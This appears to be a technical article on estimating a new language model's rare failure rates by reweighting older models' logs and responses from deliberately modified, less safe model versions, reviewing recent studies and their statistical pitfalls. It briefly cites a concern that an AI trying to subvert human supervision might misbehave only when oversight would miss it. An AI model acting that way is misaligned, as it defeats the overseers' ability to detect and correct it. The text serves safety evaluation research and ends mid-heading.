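# Estimating a new AI model's rare failure rates from earlier models' logs

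## The failure rate, the logs and the idea of reweighting

The failure rate of a language model is the probability that a response it gives in ordinary use is one its developer would count as a failure, such as help with a crime or a false claim to have used a tool. Developers want to know this rate before they release a model. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model on many conversations, have a person or a program (the grader) label each response, and calculate the share of failures. This works for failures that occur once in a thousand responses, but not for those that occur once in ten million. Even a failure that rare matters, because it would occur hundreds of times a day across all users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that they send language models billions of queries daily.

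Developers also hold logs, meaning stored conversations with their earlier models, and some of those conversations contain failures. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, uses samples from one distribution to estimate a quantity under another. It could use logged conversations with the older models (the source models) to estimate the new model's failure rate (the new model is the target model).

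The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, named the general problem low probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define it as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, has in mind a budget of a billion runs and a rate below one in a billion. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, such small probabilities matter partly because a model meets far more inputs in deployment than in training, and partly because the mix of inputs can shift and make a rare event common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the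 same setting, with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the problem on the research agenda of its Alignment Project. AISI's concern, set out in *Probabilistic Methods*, is that a system trying to subvert human supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will miss it. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay stored conversations through an unreleased model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For future work, they suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew, but they report no experiment on this.

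In ARC's version, Wu and Hilton can compute the probability of any input because they defined the input distribution themselves. But nobody has a formula for the distribution of what users will type, so a developer has only a log of samples from it.

### Defining the rate

Let c be a context, the conversation up to the point where the model must respond, and let D be the distribution of contexts in the new deployment. Let x be a response, which the target model gives with probability p(x | c). Let h(c, x) be 1 if the grader labels the response a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

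θ = average of h(c, x), with c drawn from D and x drawn from p(· | c).

This average involves chance in both the choice of context and the sampling of the response. The same θ of one in a million could mean that every context goes wrong one time in a million, or that one context in a million goes wrong every time. Wu and Hilton remove chance from the response by always taking the model's highest-scoring token. Angell and colleagues instead fix one context and estimate how likely a response to it is to be a failure. They found that chance in the response can matter a good deal. On 313 harmful requests, the single most likely response of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 responses to each, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

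By its definition, θ also depends on the grader. Suppose one response in a million is truly bad, and the grader catches all of these but wrongly flags one good response in 100,000. Then θ is about 11 in a million, and about ten out of eleven flagged responses are false alarms. Taking more samples doesn't fix this, because they measure the rate of flagged responses rather than the rate of truly bad ones.

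Williams and colleagues measured 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content and 4.6 of extremism per 100,000 assistant turns in the deployed GPT-5.4. These rates are low, but ordinary sampling can still measure them. A rate of one in ten million is about 460 times lower than the extremism rate.

### What counting costs

Draw n contexts from D, let the target model answer each one once, and divide the number of failures by n. The estimate is right on average and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. For a small rate the useful measure of error is relative: an error of 0.0001 is excellent if the rate is 10 per cent and useless if the rate is one in a million. The standard deviation divided by θ is

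√((1 − θ)/(nθ)), or about 1/√(nθ).

Since nθ is the expected number of failures in the sample, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100/θ samples, which is 100 million for a rate of one in a million and 100 billion for a rate of one in a billion.

In OpenAI's example, a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the developer simulates 1 million. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10 per cent, so the developer's estimate is zero about nine times out of ten. If one failure appears, the estimate is one in a million, which is ten times too high. A count of zero still supports an upper bound on θ, but Wu and Hilton note that the developer can't use it to distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

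### Importance sampling

Write z for a context together with a response, and p(z) for its probability in the new deployment, which is D(c) times p(x | c). Let q be some other distribution over such pairs, called the proposal, from which the developer actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

θ = Σ p(z) h(z) = Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · h(z) = average of w(z) h(z) over draws from q,

where w(z) = p(z)/q(z) is the importance weight. The recipe is to draw n pairs from q, grade them, add up the weights of the failures and divide by n. A failure that the proposal produces a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth.

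Dividing by q(z) requires it to be above zero, so the proposal must give positive probability to every failure the target model can produce. This is the coverage condition. The proposal can give zero probability to good responses, because they add nothing to the sum. Angell and colleagues use a stricter condition, that the proposal can produce every response the target can, which is safer when nobody knows in advance which responses the grader will flag.

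The variance of the estimate is (1/n)(Σ p(z) w(z) h(z) − θ²). Because h is 0 or 1, the sum equals θW, where W is the average weight among the target model's own failures. The relative error is √((W/θ − 1)/n), and counting is the case W = 1. When failures are rare, importance sampling therefore needs about W times as many samples as counting for the same relative error, so it helps if W is below 1 and hurts if W is above 1.

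The best possible proposal draws only failures, in the same proportions as the target model produces them. Every weight then equals θ, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives θ exactly. Owen calls this proposal perfect but unattainable because computing its weights requires knowing θ, so it is useful only as something to approximate.

Sample sizes based on variance can be larger than a developer needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a sharper result for rare events, judging the estimate by its ratio to the true value. Let L be the average of log(p/q) over the target's failures, where p is a failure's probability among the target's failures and q is its probability under the proposal. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A sample of roughly exp(L) is both necessary and sufficient, provided that log(p/q) stays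 close to its average. For plain counting, L is log(1/θ), so the formula gives 1/θ samples, the point at which the first failure becomes likely. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that a smaller sample gives, with high probability, an estimate well below the true value, because the sample does not yet include the failures with the heaviest weights, so the model will usually seem safer than it is.

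### An example by hand

Suppose a single context has three possible responses: a good answer, failure B and failure C. The older model is the proposal, and its log holds 1,000 responses.

| Response | Target model | Older model | Weight | Expected number in log | Sum of failure weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.998 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 890 | 0 |
| Failure B | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
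| Failure C | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |

The target model's true failure rate, θ, is 0.002. Failures make up 11 per cent of the 1,000 responses in the log, which is 55 times too high. The weights of those failures sum to 2, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.002. The average weight among the target's failures is 0.055, which gives the estimate a relative error of 16 per cent. Counting failures in 1,000 fresh responses from the target model would give a relative error of 71 per cent, and it would take about 19,000 fresh responses to match the precision of the log estimate.

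The usual check on such an estimate is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. The standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines effective sample size as a ratio of two estimators' variances, which the formula only approximates. According to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021), the formula's derivation depends on strong assumptions, and the result can be far off.

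When failures are rare, applying the formula to all responses makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Over all 1,000 responses in the table the formula gives about 893, but nearly all of that comes from good answers. Over the 110 failures alone it gives about 36, which matches the 16 per cent error.

Owen gives an example of a plausible proposal that performs badly. He wanted to estimate the chance that a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, would run past 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average and drew 10,000 samples. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one sample held 43 per cent of the weight. He then stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with counting. Stretching the other six tasks had distorted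 the samples without making a late finish much more likely.

### Bias, variance, consistency and normality

These terms describe separate properties, and an estimator can do well on one without doing well on the others. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples of the same size, bias would be the gap between the average estimate and θ, and variance would measure how much the estimates scatter. An estimator is consistent if it converges to θ as the sample grows. It is asymptotically normal if the distribution of its errors, scaled up by √n, approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, which justifies the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

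If the older model in the example never produced failure C, the estimate would converge to 0.001, half the true rate, as the log grew. It would therefore be biased and inconsistent. The bias could not be detected from the log, because every failure in it would have the same weight and the computed relative error would be below 10 per cent, lower than before.

Now suppose the older model produces C once in 100,000 responses, which gives C a weight of 100. Coverage still holds formally and the estimator is unbiased, so its average over all logs is exactly the true rate, 0.002. But about 99 logs in 100 contain no C, and their estimates are near 0.001. Almost all the others contain one C, and their estimates are near 0.101, about fifty times the true rate. The estimator is also consistent and asymptotically normal, but at 1,000 responses its distribution is still far from normal. The usual safeguard,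 computing the variance from the sample itself, fails for the same reason as the estimate, because the sample usually lacks the responses that account for most of the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this check inherently unreliable. In practice, then, coverage has to mean that the older model produces such failures often enough for the log to contain them.

A small bias can be harmless by comparison. If the developer knows the weights only up to a constant factor, it can divide the summed weights of the failures by the sum of all weights instead of by n. This self-normalised estimate is biased at any finite sample size, but Rebeschini shows in an Oxford lecture that it is consistent under a mild condition on the weights. But the proposal must now cover the good responses as well as the failures. Owen also gives a bound showing that, in the usual large-sample approximation, the relative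 error for a rare event cannot fall much below 2/√n, however good the proposal.

### What the log has to contain

The importance weight of a context and response is the product of two factors. The first is how often the context occurs in the new deployment divided by how often the developer sampled it. The second is the target model's probability of giving that response in that context divided by the proposal's. Logs can help with either factor.

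The developer can use replay, which means taking only the contexts and having the target model write new responses. The response factor is then exactly 1, and the older model's probabilities are irrelevant. Replay requires the full conversation up to the last user message and, where the model uses tools, a record of what those tools would have returned. For coding work, Williams and colleagues restored the code as it stood at the time, including files not yet under version control, and used a database of past tool calls. The grader has to label every new response.

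Replaying a uniform sample of logged contexts and counting the failures has the same error as before, 1/√(nθ). The developer can reduce the number of replays needed by picking suspicious contexts more often, such as those on which an older model failed. A context picked at fifty times the uniform rate gets a weight of 1/50, so the developer must record each context's selection probability. No choice of probabilities can make up for contexts missing from the log. For example, Williams and colleagues note that a new model's new abilities may bring failures that old conversations do not elicit.

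The other possibility is to keep the old responses along with their contexts and reweight them, as in the example worked by hand. Owen describes the general technique as a "what-if" simulation, in which the analyst reuses outcomes from one distribution to learn about another. The grader's old verdicts remain usable if the definition of failure has not changed, and the target model only has to compute its probability of producing each stored response, without generating new ones. The log must contain the exact tokens of each response, the context as the older model received it, and the probability with which the older model produced each token. If nobody saved those probabilities, the developer needs the older model and its sampling settings to recompute them.

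## Reweighting the responses that older models gave

If a developer reweights the old responses, the new model only has to score them. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, a term from reinforcement learning for judging one policy (here, one language model) on data that another policy produced. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried it on language models, but they measured average quality or task success, which are far easier to estimate than a failure rate of one in a million.

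### The weight of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response x of T tokens is a product of T conditional probabilities. With p for the target model and q for the older one, the response's part of the weight is

p(x | c)/q(x | c) = product over t = 1, …, T of p(xₜ | c, x₁…xₜ₋₁)/q(xₜ | c, x₁…xₜ₋₁).

In practice the developer adds the logarithms of the ratios, because a product of hundreds of small probabilities is too small for a computer to store.

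In a conversation with several turns, the context already contains responses by the older model, and the new model might have written different ones. Let u₁, u₂, … be the user's messages and x₁, x₂, … now be the model's whole responses. The probability of the conversation in the new deployment is

D₁(u₁) · p(x₁ | u₁) · U(u₂ | u₁, x₁) · p(x₂ | u₁, x₁, u₂) · …,

where D₁ is the distribution of opening messages and U is the probability of the user's next message given everything so far. The older deployment has the same formula with q in place of p. If D₁ and U are the same in both, they cancel, and the weight is the product of the token ratios over all the model's turns. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use the same cancellation for agents, where web pages and tool outputs take the place of the user's messages.

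The cancellation requires only that users react in the same way to the same conversation, even if they send the two models different messages. It fails if the new model attracts different users, if people give it harder tasks because they expect more of it, or if a tool's behaviour has changed since the logs were recorded. The weight then contains another ratio, which can't be computed from token probabilities.

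### What makes the weights wrong

Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the log contains the reasoning, the developer can treat it as part of the response, though this adds many tokens to the product. If the log has only the answer, the answer's probability is an average over all the reasoning that could precede it. The developer can approximate this average by generating fresh reasoning, but most of it will lead to other answers. For the older model, the average is in the denominator, so noise in the estimate also biases the weight. The approximation also requires running the new model, which the method was meant to avoid.

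Truncated sampling causes a different error. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest, so the older model's actual probability of choosing a kept token is higher than its raw probability. If the kept tokens hold 99 per cent of the probability at every step, a developer who divides by the raw probabilities gets weights about 20 times too large for a 300-token response. Truncation also reduces coverage, because a failure that needs a discarded token can't appear in the log.

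System prompts, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, change the probability of everything after them. If the log omits them, the developer scores each response in the wrong context. Saved token probabilities give the weight's denominator, the older model's probability of the response, but the developer still needs the prompt to compute the numerator, the new model's probability.

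Models with different tokenizers divide the same text into different tokens, so the developer can't compute a probability ratio for each token. The developer can still compare the probabilities the models give to the whole text. But a text can be divided into tokens in many ways, and its exact probability is the sum over all of them. Scoring only the standard division gives a somewhat low estimate.

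Even with none of these problems, computed probabilities can be unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. One of their targets was the same model with the same system prompt but a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100 per cent of the log, but the effective sample size was only 26 per cent. They suspect that the causes were mismatched tokenization, variation in the provider's service and rounding errors. A developer that runs both models on its own machines has more control over these causes, and it can run the same test before trusting any other weight.

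### How variance grows with length

Small differences between two models add up over a long response. Suppose each token's log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ratios are independent and roughly normal. The log weight of a T-token response is then roughly normal with variance 0.01T. If coverage holds, the weights average 1 under the older model, so the log weight has mean −0.005T. The average squared weight is then e^(0.01T), and the effective sample size is n divided by that number.

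| Tokens | Effective sample size divided by | Median weight | Worth of a million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.61 | 370,000 |
| 500 | 150 | 0.08 | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 0.007 | 45 |
| 2,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.00005 | less than 1 |

A standard deviation of 0.1 means that the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by about 10 per cent. In real responses, the log ratios of different tokens are not independent. If the new model has a consistently different style, they tend to be positively correlated, so the variance grows faster than in the table.

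Landesberg and Narayan sketch a proof that the older model's coverage of the target's typical responses shrinks exponentially with response length, when tokens are independent and the two models differ by a fixed amount per token. They also simulated the effect with exact weights, so that unreliable probabilities could not affect the results. For medium and large differences between the models, the share of logged responses that looked typical of the target fell from above 80 per cent at 25 tokens to below 1 per cent at 400. The error of the reweighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error of the estimate from fresh responses stayed near 0.01.

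Liu and colleagues measured the log weights of whole agent episodes on four benchmarks, covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The largest log weights had magnitudes between 18 and 35, depending on the benchmark. A log weight of 35 is a factor of about 10¹⁵. Part of this size was artificial, because half of the target's actions were random.

When a failure is complete before the response ends, a developer can leave the later tokens out of the product of probability ratios. If the first 80 tokens already contain a working recipe for a poison and nothing later could change the verdict, the later tokens' ratios average to 1, so leaving them out introduces no bias. The weight then varies only as much as that of an 80-token response.

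### The weights on the failures

As in the example worked by hand, the precision of the estimate depends on the weights of the failures, not on those of the whole log. Let θ₀ be the older model's failure rate. If every failure has the same weight, that weight must be θ/θ₀ for the estimate to come out right on average. The squared relative error, (W/θ − 1)/n, then becomes

(1/θ₀ − 1)/n, or about 1/(nθ₀).

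Here nθ₀ is the expected number of failures in the log. Counting failures in n fresh responses from the target gives a relative variance of about 1/(nθ), so for the same number of responses, the log gives a more precise estimate only if the older model failed more often than the target. A log can also be more precise because it is larger than any test the developer could practically run.

The weights usually differ from one failure to another. Landesberg and Narayan prove an identity for the average squared weight over any set of responses. Applied to the failures, it gives a squared relative error of (v/θ₀ − 1)/n, where v is the average squared weight of the older model's failures divided by the square of their average weight. If the weights are equal, v = 1. If the failures are 500 tokens long and their log weights are as spread out as in the table, v is about 150. The older model must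 then fail about 150 times as often as the target for reweighting to be as accurate as counting.

Suppose the older model failed once in 100,000 responses, the target fails once in a million, and the log holds 100 million graded responses. The log should contain about 1,000 failures. If all the weights were equal, the relative error would be 3 per cent. At 500 tokens, where v is 150, it is 39 per cent, the same as 6.7 million fresh responses from the target would give, so the log is still useful. Deliberately using a source model that fails more often is one way to get more from such logs. At 2,000 tokens the relative error is about 70,000 per cent, and the log is useless.

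### A failure mode that is new

Suppose the target has two ways of failing. Failure A occurs once in a million responses with the target and occurred once in 10,000 with the older model, so its weight is 0.01. Failure B, which is new, occurs nine times in a million with the target and would have occurred once in a trillion with the older model. The target's true failure rate is ten in a million.

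A log of 10 million responses should contain about 1,000 cases of A, but the chance that it contains even one case of B is about 1 in 100,000. The estimate will therefore be close to one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. The computed relative error will be only 3 per cent, and nothing in the calculation will show that the estimate is wrong.

Checking whether all the weights average 1 would not reliably reveal the gap if the responses are 500 tokens long and vary as in the table. The missing failures lower that average by only nine in a million, while its standard error is about 0.004, over 400 times the shortfall. To find B, the developer needs responses from outside this log.

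### A high effective sample size without coverage

Landesberg and Narayan found a similar problem when they measured average quality. Besides the copy of Llama 3.3 70B, their targets were the same model with a changed system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model set up to give unhelpful answers. A cheap model scored every answer, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. With raw weights, the effective sample size for these three targets was between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of the log.

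They then smoothed the weights by averaging them over responses that had similar scores from the cheap model. This raised the effective sample size to between 82 and 95 per cent. But when they used the estimates to pick the better of two models, they were right 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With the best method that used fresh responses from each target model, they were right 94 per cent of the time.

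Much of this follows from the weights being nearly equal. An effective sample size of 95 per cent means that their standard deviation is only about 0.23 around a mean of 1, so the weighted average can't move far from the log's plain average, which describes the older model. Smoothing did cut the average error by 84 per cent, from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale of 0 to 1, but that figure excludes the unhelpful target. The remaining targets were probably close enough in quality to the older model for its average to be a good guess. A developer who smoothed weights like this could report roughly the older model's failure rate as the new model's.

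To measure coverage directly, Landesberg and Narayan calculated how surprising each response was to the target, averaged over its tokens. They set a cutoff that 90 per cent of the target's own responses fall below, then counted the share of logged responses below it. The share was 80 per cent for the copy and 19 to 49 per cent for the other three targets. They advise against relying on logs when the share is below 70 per cent, a threshold they set for detecting differences of about 0.02 in average quality with 5,000 prompts.

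They can't tell how much of the failure came from poor coverage and how much from unreliable probabilities. Their simulation with exact weights shows that poor coverage alone is enough to cause the failure, and the test with the copy shows that the probabilities were also unreliable.

A high share on this measure would not show that the log covers rare failures either. The measure reflects the target's typical responses, and failures that make up a millionth of the total could all be missing from the log without changing it. Landesberg and Narayan also prove a lower bound on the error of reweighted estimates, but it depends on random variation in the score of a given response. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same response, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative, so the developer has to work from the weights on the failures instead.

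### Clipping and self-normalising

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap, so that no single response can dominate the estimate. This always biases a failure rate estimate downwards, because clipping can only shrink a failure's contribution. With a fixed cap, the bias remains however large the log becomes. Clipping reduces the weights of failures that the new model produces much more often than the old one did, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. A clipped estimate can help establish a lower bound on the failure rate, but a developer deciding on a release usually wants an upper bound.

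Clipping does little harm when few weights are very large. In a pilot with seven users and 280 rated turns, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29 per cent of the weights reached the cap (*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*). They reweighted only the choice among four tool options and two styles, not the text of the response. Logs can cover these eight combinations much more easily than every possible text. Reweighting might therefore work better for a failure that consists of calling the wrong tool than for one spread over a long answer, as long as the developer can calculate the probability of the call.

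Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and cancels any error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor. It doesn't cancel errors that grow with response length, such as the one from truncated sampling. When one response has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to 1 if that response failed and close to 0 otherwise.

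Liu and colleagues observed this collapse in agents. They made five versions of each target by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, ran them in the real environment to get their true scores, and checked whether each method could rank the versions from logs alone. They gave the reweighting methods the older model's actual token probabilities. On both household-task configurations, self-normalised estimates had a rank correlation of zero with the true scores because a single episode held nearly all the weight. Plain importance sampling averaged −0.61 over six configurations, so it tended to rank the versions backwards. Self-normalised estimates averaged 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute their good results on the other configurations to ties among numbers too small for the computer to represent.

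### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate combines reweighting with a predictor g, such as a cheap model that guesses the grader's verdict on a response:

estimate = average of g over the target's responses + average of w · (h − g) over the log.

The first term is the predictor's estimate, and the second corrects its errors using graded responses from the log. The combined estimate is consistent if either the weights or the predictor is right. The first term requires responses from the target, so the developer can no longer work from old responses alone. The method saves on grading, which helps when a careful human verdict costs much more than generating a response.

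When the two models differ a lot, the correction tends to disappear. In the table above, the median weight at 2,000 tokens is 0.00005, so the second term is nearly always close to zero and the estimate is just the predictor's answer, including its errors. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for predictors that err consistently in one direction, and also shows that the occasional very large weight then makes the variance high.

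Failures are even harder to predict well when they are rare. A predictor that never predicts a failure makes g zero everywhere, which reduces the estimate to plain reweighting. But if the predictor wrongly flags one in 10,000 good responses, it adds 100 in a million to the first term. If the true rate is one in a million, the correction has to remove nearly all of that using noisy weights.

Xiang and colleagues propose a method, OTROPE, that replaces the token ratios and needs no token probabilities. It turns each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning, then chooses weights that make the older models' graded responses resemble the target's responses as closely as possible. They tested it on two public datasets with four targets, estimating how often people preferred a target's responses to those of other models. With one of their two predictors, the average error was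 0.01 to 0.10 for OTROPE, 0.07 to 0.13 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.26 to 0.41 for plain importance sampling. Correcting the predictor without reweighting gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.14, about the same as the doubly robust estimate.

This comparison is weaker evidence against token-based weights than it looks, because Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities for these models and trained a classifier to approximate the weights for the older methods. Their own method assumes that responses with similar meanings have similar prediction errors. This is reasonable for preferences, but a single wrong digit can make a drug dose lethal while barely changing the vector that represents the response. An error of 0.01 is also 10,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

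The other studies also found little benefit from adding reweighted logs to a predictor. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, the best of these doubly robust methods ranked pairs of models correctly 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent for a method that used fresh responses and no log weights. In Liu and colleagues' agent tests, doubly robust estimates had an average rank correlation of −0.15.

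Liu and colleagues propose avoiding the weights by training a world model, a simulator that learns from old episodes how the environment responds. The target agent then acts in the simulator. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was positive in all six configurations. But five of the six correlations rest on only five points, and one has a 95 per cent interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Inaccurate scores can also produce a correct ranking, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that the simulator can estimate a failure rate. A simulator trained on old episodes also has little data on situations that were rare or absent in them.

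### Pooling logs from several older models

A developer with logs from several older models can combine them, and the choice of weights makes a large difference. The obvious choice is to divide the target's probability by that of the model that wrote the response. It is usually better to treat all the logs as one sample from a mixture. If model j supplied nⱼ of the n responses, the weight is

w = p(x | c) / [ (n₁/n) q₁(x | c) + (n₂/n) q₂(x | c) + … ].

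*Parallel adaptive reweighting importance sampling for Bayesian astrophysics* (Liu and Chua, 2026) uses the same formula, called deterministic-mixture weighting, for proposals that change during sampling. With a fixed set of older models, the estimate is unbiased as long as each failure could have come from at least one of them.

Suppose a failure has probability 0.001 under the target, 0.1 under the first older model and 0.00001 under the second, and each older model has supplied 1,000 responses. The log should contain about 100 of these failures, nearly all from the first model. If the developer weights each failure by dividing its probability under the target by its probability under the model that wrote it, the first model's failures each have a weight of 0.01. The estimate is then 100 × 0.01/2,000, or 0.0005, which is half the true rate. The missing half would come from the second model's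 failures, which have a weight of 100 but appear in only about one log in 100. With mixture weights, every failure has a weight of about 0.02 whichever model wrote it, and the estimate is 0.001, the true rate.

Using the mixture requires the developer to score every response under every older model, so it must keep all those models able to run with their original sampling settings. For five logs of a million responses each, the denominators require 25 million scorings, instead of five million probabilities that the developer might have saved when the models wrote the responses. Differences in tokenizers or truncation rules need the same care as before, now for each model in the mixture.

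The formula also assumes that all the older models received contexts from the same distribution. Logs from different years often break this assumption, because the users and their requests changed along with the models. The developer then needs to know how likely each context was in each period, which token probabilities don't provide.

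## Drawing responses from a model that fails more often

A log contains only the responses that older models gave. A developer who generates and grades new responses can choose which model to draw them from, and several studies from 2026 did this to estimate failure rates that are hard or impossible to measure by counting. They drew responses from modified versions of the target model or from the target itself, and none used an older release.

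### What makes a source model useful

The squared relative error of a reweighted estimate is (v/θ₀ − 1)/n, where θ₀ is the source's failure rate and v measures how unequal the weights of its failures are. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the same quantity into two parts:

squared relative error = (1/n) · [(1 − θ₀)/θ₀ + (v − 1)/θ₀].

The first part is large when the source seldom fails. The second is large when the source's mix of failures differs from the target's, and it is zero only if the proportions are identical, because all failures then have the same weight. A useful source therefore fails often, in all the ways the target does, and in similar proportions.

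Suppose the target has two ways of failing, A and B, and each occurs once in 2 million responses, so θ is one in a million. If all failures of one kind have the same weight, the formula gives the number of responses needed for a relative error of 10 per cent:

| Source | Failure rate | Ratio of A to B | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself (counting) | 0.0001% | 1 to 1 | 100 million |
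| Older model, same mix | 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 100,000 |
| Older model, uneven mix | 0.1% | 99 to 1 | 2.5 million |
| Mildly modified target | 20% | 1 to 1 | 400 |
| Strongly modified target | 90% | 999 to 1 | 28,000 |

The strongly modified target fails most often, but it almost never produces B, so it needs about 70 times as many responses as the mildly modified one. There is a 64 per cent chance that B never appears in 500 of its responses, and missing B would roughly halve the estimate.

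An older, less safe model may well fail often enough, but whether its failures occur in the right proportions depends on what changed between the releases. Suppose the older model produced A once in 1,000 responses and B once in 100,000, and better safety training reduced each to one in 2 million. The older model's failures are then the wrong mix, as in the third row of the table, because it produces A 100 times as often as B while the new model produces them equally often. The older model's responses may also lack failures that come from the new model's new abilities. Even when both models fail in the same way, they may word the failure differently, which makes the weights more unequal as responses get longer.

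A source derived from the target has the same tokenizer and much of the same knowledge and style, so its responses should differ from the target's mainly in what the modification changed. The developer can also weaken the modification, which gives fewer failures but more equal weights. An earlier checkpoint of the target, saved before safety training was complete, might be a reasonable compromise. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models and become improbable only through later training, but it does not test a checkpoint as a source.

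### Modified versions of the target

Angell and colleagues tested derived sources on five open models: two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each target, they made a version that fails more often and drew 1,000 of its responses to each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier. An automated judge labelled the responses. For comparison, they counted the failures among 10,000 of the target's own responses to each request.

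The paper reports that reweighting generally matched the large counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 reweighted responses were enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴. A failure that rare would have only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 500 responses from the target.

But the large counts are a weak standard for the rarest failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 responses contain one failure on average, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the count was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9 per cent of the 313 requests produced any failure, so the comparison covers about 56 of them. Leaving out the zeros also biases the remaining counts upward. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of producing a failure in 10,000 responses, and if it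 does, its counted rate is at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are far too small to check. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². It may be correct, but the estimate would also be very small if the source missed the target's usual way of failing.

A second test used harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination. On two models, reweighting was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

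Each of these estimates applies to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, the estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11 per cent of the original wordings and 61 per cent of the worst paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate in deployment.

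They could still predict the risk across a set of similar requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a rate above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30 per cent of the paraphrases and predicted the worst rates among the other 70 per cent fairly accurately. But both groups came from the same 309 requests, and users of a new model may ask for things that no test set contains.

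### Mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues used two techniques to keep the weights from varying too much. The first is to mix the source with the target at every token:

q_mix = (1 − α) · q + α · p.

Because q_mix is at least αp, no token's ratio p/q_mix can exceed 1/α. This guarantees coverage, but it only loosely limits the weight of a long response because the token ratios multiply. With α = 0.5, the cap for a 100-token response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In practice, mixing helps mainly by making the two distributions more alike.

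Mixing whole responses in a defensive mixture gives a much stronger guarantee. If the developer draws 10 per cent of the responses entirely from the target and the rest from the source, and computes weights from the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, however long the response is. However, the 10 per cent drawn from the target will almost never contain a failure.

The second technique, switching, uses the source to generate the first k tokens and the target to generate the rest. Every later ratio is then exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the first k tokens. In the earlier example of two models whose token probabilities differ by about 10 per cent, switching after 50 of 500 tokens cuts the average squared weight from about 150 to about 1.6. Switching works best when the opening of a response largely determines whether it will fail. If the failure would come late, the target will usually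 complete the response without failing, so the source's higher failure rate no longer helps.

Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the modification, the mixing share and the switching point by trying combinations on a tenth of the requests. They searched with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one, and then used the chosen combination for all the requests. On every model, this combination had a lower error than sources with other strengths. Stronger modification produced more failures, but beyond some point the growing mismatch with the target outweighed the benefit.

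### Rates down to one in a billion

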